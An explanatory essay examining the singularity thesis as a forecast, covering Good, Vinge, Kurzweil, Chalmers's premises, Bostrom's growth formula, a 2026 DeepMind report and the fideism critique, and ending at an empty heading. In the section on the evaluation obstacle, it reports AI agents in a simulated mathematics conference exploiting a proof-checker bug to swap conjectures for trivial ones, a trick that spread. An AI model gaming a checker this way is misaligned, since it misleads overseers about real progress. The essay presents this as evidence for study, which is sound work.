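# The singularity thesis as a forecast: how much of it rests on evidence, and how machine skills compare with human ones

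## What the singularity thesis predicts

The singularity thesis is the forecast that machines will match human intelligence, then rapidly and vastly exceed it, and so end the predictable course of human history. Mathematicians discussed a similar idea in the 1950s, science fiction writers and futurists took it up in the 1980s and 1990s, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it until about 2010. In 2026 the heads of some AI companies announced that the singularity had already begun. These people did not all mean the same thing by "singularity".

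### Where the idea came from

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at zero. It reached this subject second-hand, through a memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for colleagues after his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The wording is Ulam's, and the remark is a single sentence in a long memoir and does not mention thinking machines.

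The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines into the thesis. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He described his conclusions as mainly his own opinions, including his view that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

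Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 opinion article and then at length in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had been speaking of ordinary progress, without the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential. That intelligence might come from AI, but Vinge also thought that large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain.

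The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their machines, while Vinge had written of the end of the human era. In the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his date of about 2045 and stressed that the word is a metaphor for how hard the change is for present minds to understand. He added that people will enhance their own thinking quickly enough to adapt, which makes his version much milder than a point where all models fail.

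### Parity, leap and speed

As a forecast, the thesis combines three claims. The parity claim is that machines will be able to do the intellectual work that humans do. The leap claim is that machines at that level will lead to machines far beyond it. The speed claim is that the leap will take months or years rather than many decades.

Human-level AI is a system that satisfies the parity claim, meaning that it does the intellectual work of people about as well as people do. A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all such work, which is close to Good's definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the thesis, cites examples of how large that gap could be. One pair of researchers requires a level 100 to 1,000 times the human one, and the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far above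 the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A human-like mind running a million times faster would be weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would take a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce one. A dog's mind sped up to think a thousand years of thoughts in an afternoon might still not reach a single human insight.

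Some people accept one of the three claims and reject the next. Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity drew more than twenty commentaries, and Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the first batch, sorted many of them by the premise they dispute. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies that the brain is computational, which undercuts one of the main arguments for parity. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander disputes the leap, arguing that as machines grow more intelligent, each gain may bring a smaller gain in their ability to design other machines. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and focuses entirely on the question of growth.

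Someone could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still reject the speed claim. Awret explains that Chalmers's "before too long" means within centuries, and his "soon after" means within decades or years. A world that reached human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2090 would fit his conclusion, but it would not be what most people picture as a singularity.

The claims also do not each depend on the one before. Good's mechanism needs machines skilled at designing machines, and a system might have that skill while lacking many others that people have. Two of Vinge's routes, through biology and through brain–computer links, reach superhuman intelligence without any machine that matches a person on its own.

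Evidence for parity between machines and humans does not automatically support the thesis's other claims. The founding texts move between the claims rather quickly. Vinge writes in a parenthesis that he has "little doubt" that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, a superior one will follow shortly. Good argues that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gives no calculation for the doubling.

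### One word, three meanings

The word "singularity" covers at least three different ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated on its blog in 2007. He described a modest core and a strong version of each.

The core claim of accelerating change, Kurzweil's school, is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a forecaster can read roughly when AI will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that smarter minds will make the future stranger than any gadget could. In the strong version, nobody can predict what a superior mind will do without being equally clever, so the future is wholly unpredictable once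 such minds exist. The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky holds it too. Its core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while their strong versions conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The forecaster can't justify any prediction beyond that arrival if the strong horizon view is right. Under the strong explosion view, the curve itself is wrong, because progress will speed up sharply once fast machines are doing the research. These two views are also hard to reconcile with each other, since anyone who forecasts a rapid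 climb to the limits of physics is already predicting a great deal about what lies beyond the horizon.

Kurzweil and Vinge each draw on more than one of these ideas. In Kurzweil's questions and answers on his 2005 book, machines gain access to their own design and improve it in ever quicker cycles, which is Good's explosion. Kurzweil also borrows the event horizon, but claims that people can see past it well enough to draw conclusions, much as physicists do with black holes. Vinge based his own date largely on the steady curve of computer hardware. Anyone defending or attacking "the singularity" therefore has to say which of these ideas they mean. As a forecast, the thesis is mostly Good's, with a date from Kurzweil's curves and a consequence from Vinge.

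### Kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement over speed is about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

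A short argument leads to hyperbolic growth. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) quotes it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* from an early text by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI programs running on those computers take over the research. After two years the programs think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and the next in three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

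All four curves in the table below start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. After t years, linear growth gives 1 + t/2, exponential growth gives 2^(t/2), the hyperbola just described gives 4/(4 − t), and an S-curve with a ceiling of 10 gives 10/(1 + 9 × (2/3)^t).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
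| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | – | 8.7 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | – | 10.0 |

Exponential growth is slower than its reputation suggests. In the table, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At 2% a year, as Thorstad points out, the same growth takes almost 350 years. Many defenders of an explosion therefore propose hyperbolic growth instead. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Kurzweil claims that some trends are "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. These curves rise faster than exponential ones but stay finite at every date.

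The exponential and the S-curve also look alike early on. At year 3 they differ by about 4%, less than the error in most real measurements, but by year 20 they differ a hundredfold. World population shows how extrapolating a trend can go wrong. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model fitted the trend with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad contrasts this with a 2019 United Nations projection in which the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

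A physical quantity is unlikely to follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity. Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and concedes that the laws of physics probably rule it out. He argues that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that growth could stop at those limits and still transform the world. That seems right, but growth could also slow long before reaching them.

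### A quantity, a threshold and a date

A forecast can be checked only if it names something measurable, a level it must reach, and a date. Good gave a date but no measurement. Vinge said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if the forecast failed, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Few advocates have offered that much. His claim about a horizon beyond which our models stop working is harder to test, because forecasts often fail anyway and a few more failures would not show that every model had stopped working.

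Kurzweil came closest to a testable statement, because his forecast gives a quantity, a threshold and a date. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He puts the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projects that $1,000 will buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world is then spending $10¹² a year on computers, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

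By the same arithmetic, each year's new machines would already match the computing power of all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the singularity should wait for a further factor of a billion. Kurzweil's target is also an amount of hardware, so factories could meet it on time without any machine being much cleverer than a person, and a superintelligence could equally well appear years earlier.

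Measuring intelligence directly is no easier, because it has no agreed unit. Thorstad mentions the claim that artificial intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. That factor equals twenty-five doublings, one every two years, which is a reasonable description of computer chips but not necessarily of intelligence. The choice of unit also determines the shape of the curve. If every doubling of computing power adds five points to a test score, exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in the score.

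Each of the three claims therefore needs its own test. For parity, a forecaster could take a fixed list of paid intellectual tasks and name the year by which machines will complete, say, 95% of them to a professional standard. Testing the leap requires a measure that can register performance well above the human level, which excludes any exam on which good students already get full marks. Speed is the time between the dates of parity and the leap. Before either date, forecasters can track how long their chosen quantity takes to double. Doubling times shrink if growth is hyperbolic, stay constant if it is exponential and lengthen if it follows an S-curve.

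## The argument that human-level machines would lead to far more intelligent ones

Good's case for an intelligence explosion depends on the premise that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities" at which an ultraintelligent machine, by definition, surpasses every person. The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will build such a machine. A machine could outperform people at law, medicine and mathematics and still be a mediocre designer of machines. It would then not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and no explosion would follow from it.

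Yampolskiy (2017) takes the same step in a more recent defence of the thesis, *The Singularity May Be Near*. He argues that a superintelligence is better than people in all domains, including AI research, and so will improve its own design if improvement is possible. He concedes that this condition is speculative.

In an earlier essay, Good (1962) treated design skill as something that people would have to teach a machine. Researchers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, explain to it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". This is a better forecast than the famous one because it allows for the possibility that the machine would fail to learn what it was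 taught.

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if the first machine is a better designer than the people who designed it, it can design something better than itself, and that the same reasoning applies to its successor. This reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, and a long chain of tiny improvements might never get far beyond the human level. Chalmers also restates the argument with explicit premises, one of which is meant to address this problem.

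### Chalmers's three premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon after be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can set aside the dispute over whether a machine that behaves intelligently really thinks.

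He offers two arguments for the first premise. According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be a human-level AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

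In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers demoted the evolutionary argument to a secondary role, partly because of an objection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligence may evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. For emulation, Chalmers allowed about a century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates.

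These arguments support the possibility of human-level AI much better than any date for it. In 2010, Chalmers thought that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. AI companies have since relied on machine learning, which he listed as a further possibility, rather than on either of the two routes his arguments describe.

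The second premise concerns how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary programs are extendible, as are learning algorithms, which researchers can refine and run for longer. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate emulation of an average brain would still have only average intelligence.

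This creates some tension between the premises, because emulation is his main support for the first but does little to support the second directly. Chalmers answers that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would soon find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it assumes that a lot of ordinary research is enough to get beyond the human level. The machine-learning route avoids this problem. An opponent would then have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that people can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and a limit that happened to fall at the human level would be an odd coincidence.

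### The proportionality thesis

For the third premise, Chalmers describes a numbered series of machines, each created by the one before. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount, and every later machine must exceed its own creator by at least as much. Enough of these steps add up to superintelligence. The argument therefore works only if each machine can create the next. This follows from the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

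If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, 49 generations are enough to get there from the human level. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Yampolskiy points out that diminishing returns need not have a ceiling. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit although its terms shrink towards zero. Machines that improved in this way could still become far more intelligent than humans, but only very slowly. If the successive gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, in proportion to that series, a hundredfold increase takes more than 10¹⁹ generations.

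Chalmers offers little positive evidence for proportionality. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains well above 10% in the next generation. As an example, he compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing similar. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing.

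Chalmers regards the proportionality thesis as an open question. In his reply to commentators, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis, and wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had come closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every increase to be at least a fixed size. This answer is logically sound, but it leaves open whether machines could keep making increases of that size.

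Chalmers also passed on a parody that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone taught to surpass all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody follows the same steps as Good's argument, yet nobody expects the result. Chalmers thinks it fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the capacity of the brain probably limits the whole process. Designing AI may differ from teaching in both respects, but showing this would take facts about AI design, because the two arguments have the same form.

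Chalmers shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, if better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. It also needs a link between that capacity and the ones people care about, such as the ability to do science. Whether these two conditions hold is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one capacity to another. Chalmers finds an explosion in science more plausible than one in happiness. In principle, the process could also begin below the human level, with a system that is poor at most things but able to improve itself.

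### The defeaters

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include disasters and resource shortages. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run down because they lack a resource such as energy, although he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. People may decide not to build such systems, or governments may forbid it. The machines may also decline to create successors, because people designed them that way or because they judge that successors would be against their interests.

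He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason the explosion would not happen. When he raised the idea of prevention at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that the government would not try to prevent the explosion, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

The phrase "absent defeaters" makes the conclusion conditional, so a forecaster must still estimate how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers tries to keep the phrase from making the argument trivial by counting only things that prevent a capacity from being used. Diminishing returns or a ceiling on intelligence don't count, because they would mean that the capacity never existed. He admits that the distinction is blurry for shortages of resources. For example, machines in 2040 might be able to design far better successors but have to wait thirty years for enough chips. On one reading,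 the argument would still be sound because the shortage would be a temporary defeater, but it would have failed as a forecast.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

The most dramatic version of the thesis combines an intelligence explosion with a speed explosion. Chalmers credits the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. In Chalmers's own version, each generation of machines works for two years, as the machines experience time, to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years of ordinary time, as in Yudkowsky's argument about doubling speeds.

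The argument depends on the assumptions that no part of the cycle takes a fixed amount of calendar time and that each improvement needs no more thought than the one before. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, and the last would have to go from first idea to working machine in about a fifth of a microsecond. If every generation also needed three months to manufacture its hardware, the 49 generations would take about 16 years, and their pace would settle at one every three months. If instead each generation needed twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, so every generation would take two years and all 49 would take 98 years.

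Hutter separates speed from intelligence more carefully than most writers on the subject. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, and asks what happens when the computers running it get faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. Outsiders see a speed explosion, with activity that soon becomes too fast to follow, but perhaps no one in the virtual world has become more intelligent.

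The result changes if only the inhabitants or only their surroundings speed up. An inhabitant who thinks faster in an unchanged world has more time to reflect on each observation and should decide better, though there may be a limit to what anyone can extract from a fixed amount of information. If only the surroundings speed up, each decision draws on more information but less thought. The owners of the computers could also use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. A larger society may invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

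He also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. It would in a world containing only noughts and crosses, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but computing it is not feasible. For the real world, Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as average performance over all the environments an agent might face, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores lie between zero and one, and the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can fully run. Machines could keep getting closer to that score without their own scores exploding.

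Progress towards a ceiling can look like an explosion on some scales. Hutter imagines chess programs whose strength rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we relabel a strength of I as 1/(1 − I), their strength grows towards infinity, even though they play the same games. He thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess. He also thinks people are probably far below the maximum intelligence possible in the real world, but he can't rule out that they are already close to it.

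In his reply, Chalmers argues that speed alone might be enough. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us, even if its thoughts were ordinary human ones. For most practical purposes that seems right. The example is slightly flawed, because much of the project's time went into building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have sped up that construction much less.

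### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the chain of generations with a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is hard to dispute as a definition, but the forecast depends on assumptions about how the two terms change as the system grows more intelligent.

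Bostrom assumes that the system contributes to its own design in proportion to its intelligence, which resembles the proportionality thesis. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant, this assumption produces only exponential growth. Thorstad reports that Bostrom also assumes recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Together, the two assumptions produce hyperbolic growth.

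His 18-month model can be reconstructed as follows. Intelligence, I, starts at 1. The human designers working alone would double it every 18 months, and the system at first contributes as much effort as they do. Then dI/dt = c(1 + I) × I, where c is about 0.0385 per month. The 1 in the brackets is the designers' effort, the I beside it is the system's, and the I outside the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance. Intelligence then becomes infinite at 18 months, and the first row of the table gives the earlier milestones. The other rows change only the assumption about recalcitrance.

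| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 17.9 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

One of the three cases ends in an explosion and another takes two millennia, but all three would be hard to tell apart early on. They begin at the same rate, and the time to the first doubling differs by only a factor of two.

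Bostrom used Moore's law, the observed doubling of computer chips' capacity about every two years, to argue that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls. He reasoned that if a system's capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold.

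Bostrom also sorted the possible transitions by length. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, lists three types: slow takeoff (decades or centuries), moderate takeoff (months or years) and fast takeoff (minutes to days). The 18-month model falls in the moderate category. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff was much more likely than a slow one.

### Google DeepMind's four pathways

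*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, is the most detailed recent treatment. It takes human-level AI as given and examines how it might lead to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, a system must outperform, on virtually any problem, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

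They describe four pathways, which could operate in parallel:

- Scaling means using more computing power, larger models and more data.
- A paradigm shift would replace today's methods of building AI with better ones.
- Many human-level systems could combine into a group that is far more capable than its members, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist can.
- In recursive improvement, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI researchers.

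Scaling is the only one with a record that forecasters can extrapolate. Each year, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. These multiply to roughly 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold annual growth in what they call effective compute. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They don't claim to know how much capability this would add. If each fixed gain in capability needs ten times the computing power of the last, the same growth gives only linear progress.

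Computing power matters more for machines than for people because it multiplies the advantages of being digital. Programs can run faster, remember more, copy themselves with everything they have learned, and share experience directly. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single system were more intelligent than a person. This standard is easier to meet than that of Chalmers, who required a system as far above us as we are above mice. This view is also in slight tension with Hutter's own doubts in 2012 about whether larger groups make more intelligent decisions.

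Recursive improvement is the pathway closest to Good's argument, and Genewein and colleagues divide it into three processes. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors. They can produce proofs, tools and data that later systems learn from, just as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by training on games it played against itself. Groups of systems can specialise and use the resources they save to grow. Genewein and colleagues have no past case on which to base a forecast, and they consider anything from hyperbolic growth to an early fizzle possible.

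The same report lists seven obstacles, each with something that might offset it.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh, high-quality training material runs short | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep multiplying | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network may never reach the human level | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
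| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of cheap artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Groups of systems, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | No one has a fast, reliable test of general ability above the human level | AI-made tests, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
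| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues argue that artificial researchers could offset the growing difficulty of research. Keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, a figure sceptics often cite. Training more people is slow and expensive, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues add that this covers only the thinking, since artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments and better chips would still need factories.

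The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern AI model could do if its training data were just as large but contained only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from observing and testing the physical world, the pace of experiments would limit self-improvement. No one has run this test at full scale, so their answer is an intuition, though a reasonable one.

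Genewein and colleagues describe more direct evidence for the evaluation problem. In a simulated mathematics conference, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others. A self-improving system that relied on a checker like this one could record rapid progress while getting no better at mathematics.

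## The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith

Chalmers calls the key premise of his argument an open question, but many people who expect a singularity are far more confident. The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, accused such people of fideism, which means holding a belief on faith, without support from proof or observation. Their chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, appeared with two replies in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). They criticize the believers' grounds without arguing that the singularity won't happen, and they accept that people who believe something on faith may turn out to be right.

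### Miracles and machines

Bringsjord and colleagues define "The Singularity" as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They consider a century generous, since Yudkowsky expected in 1996 that such machines would arrive by 2021. Their definition requires machines to match human intelligence and then far surpass it, but not to do so quickly, since a leap that took ninety years could still qualify.

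They call this kind of event "wutr", for weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if learning that it was coming would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behaviour a great deal. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has yet observed, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their main examples are the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. They don't claim that the singularity is supernatural, but nobody can directly observe it or the miracles, so a believer in either needs some other kind of support. Philosophers of religion have spent centuries working out what that support might be.

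They grade the support on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which has nine grades ranging from certainly false to certain. The argument uses the top five.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | Truths of logic and arithmetic, such as 1 = 1 |
| Evident | A healthy, sober person sees a coffee cup on the desk |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The evidence is strong enough for a US court to convict someone of murder |
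| Probable | The defendant more likely than not did it, which is too weak for a conviction |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person would not bet either way |

Rationalists, in the chapter's sense, believe in such an event only if they have a formally valid argument for it whose premises are all at least probable. Stricter rationalists require premises that are evident or certain. Empiricists require direct perception of the event or being, perhaps with some deduction added. Fideists believe with little or no evidence. The chapter treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest inference, so fideists include anyone whose arguments all have at least one premise that is no better than counterbalanced.

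No forecast can meet the empiricist standard, since nobody perceives the future, so a forecaster has to meet the rationalist one. That standard is less restrictive than it sounds, because anyone who extrapolates a trend can make the argument valid by adding the premise that the trend will continue. The dispute is then about whether that premise is probable. The weakest-link rule is too lenient. If each of three steps has a 60% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 22%. For all three to be more likely than not to hold, each would need a chance of about 79%.

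Bringsjord and Bringsjord had been harsher in a 2011 abstract, also titled *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They described fideists as people who believe without evidence, or even because the evidence is against the belief, and they dismissed belief in the singularity as at best "a religious view of the lowest order". The 2012 definition also covers people who offer arguments, if those arguments are weak enough.

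Calling belief in the singularity fideistic stretches the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes the view that faith is independent of reason or even hostile to it. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Charlie Stross's *Federov's Rapture* wondered whether Bringsjord knew what a fideist was, since his paper acknowledged that believers had arguments and promised to debunk them. Good and Chalmers appeal to reason throughout. If their arguments fail, they have reasoned badly or claimed too much. Kierkegaard, the chapter's model fideist, instead recommended believing that Abraham had a duty both to kill his son and to spare him.

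### Infinite-time Turing machines

Bringsjord and colleagues test a shortened version of Chalmers's argument that omits his time limits and the phrase "absent defeaters". They concentrate on the first premise, that there will be human-level AI, and ask where it belongs on Chisholm's scale.

Their case that it isn't certain comes from the theory of computation. The Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can, but it can't solve some precisely defined problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program may not settle this, because a program that hasn't stopped yet may still do so. Hamkins (2002), in *Infinite time Turing machines*, describes an imaginary machine that keeps computing after infinitely many steps.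 Such a machine could run the program, make a mark if it stopped, and check for the mark after infinitely many steps.

If human minds are infinite-time Turing machines, all AI consists of ordinary Turing machines, and the process of creating AI is itself an ordinary computation, then it is easy to prove that AI can never reach the human level. These assumptions don't contradict one another, so logic and mathematics alone cannot guarantee human-level AI. But this shows very little, since it is also logically possible that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

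The three authors then take a much bigger step. They hold that the same reasoning keeps the premise from being evident or beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has shown beyond reasonable doubt that human minds stay within the Turing limit. But a possibility isn't a reasonable doubt merely because it is consistent. A murder defendant might have an unknown identical twin, and a jury would want some sign of the twin before acquitting. Reasonable doubt about the premise would likewise need evidence that minds exceed the limit. Bringsjord has argued at book length that they do, and on the podcast Multiverses he again maintained that people are capable of such "hypercomputation".

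In a reply in the 2012 volume, Michael Anissimov objects that decades of cognitive science and a preference for simpler explanations favour the view that the brain is a massively parallel Turing machine. He also cites the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can. If intelligence is a collection of mental routines, and those routines are a fuzzy kind of algorithm, then an ordinary computer could be intelligent. Anissimov suspects that his opponents start from an intuition that humans are exceptional and look for arguments afterwards. He points out that scientists have already abandoned the immaterial soul and the idea that people are separate from the animal kingdom.

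The Church–Turing thesis supports Anissimov's case less than he suggests. It concerns what algorithms can do, and Bringsjord thinks some human thinking isn't algorithmic, so Anissimov's case depends on the claim about mental routines. His guess about motives doesn't help either, since people sometimes find good arguments for what they already wanted to believe. William Rapaport states the burden of proof better in *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a planned debate book with Bringsjord. He writes that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and no such argument is as widely accepted as the proof about the halting problem.

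It is also hard to see how a brain could perform infinite computation. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, discusses "Zeno-machines", which would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Each step would take half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. Any doubt that a physical machine could keep halving its step time forever applies equally to neurons. Hypercomputation might take some other form, but until someone finds it in the brain, it gives us little reason to doubt the first premise.

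### Chalmers on the "logically brittle" argument

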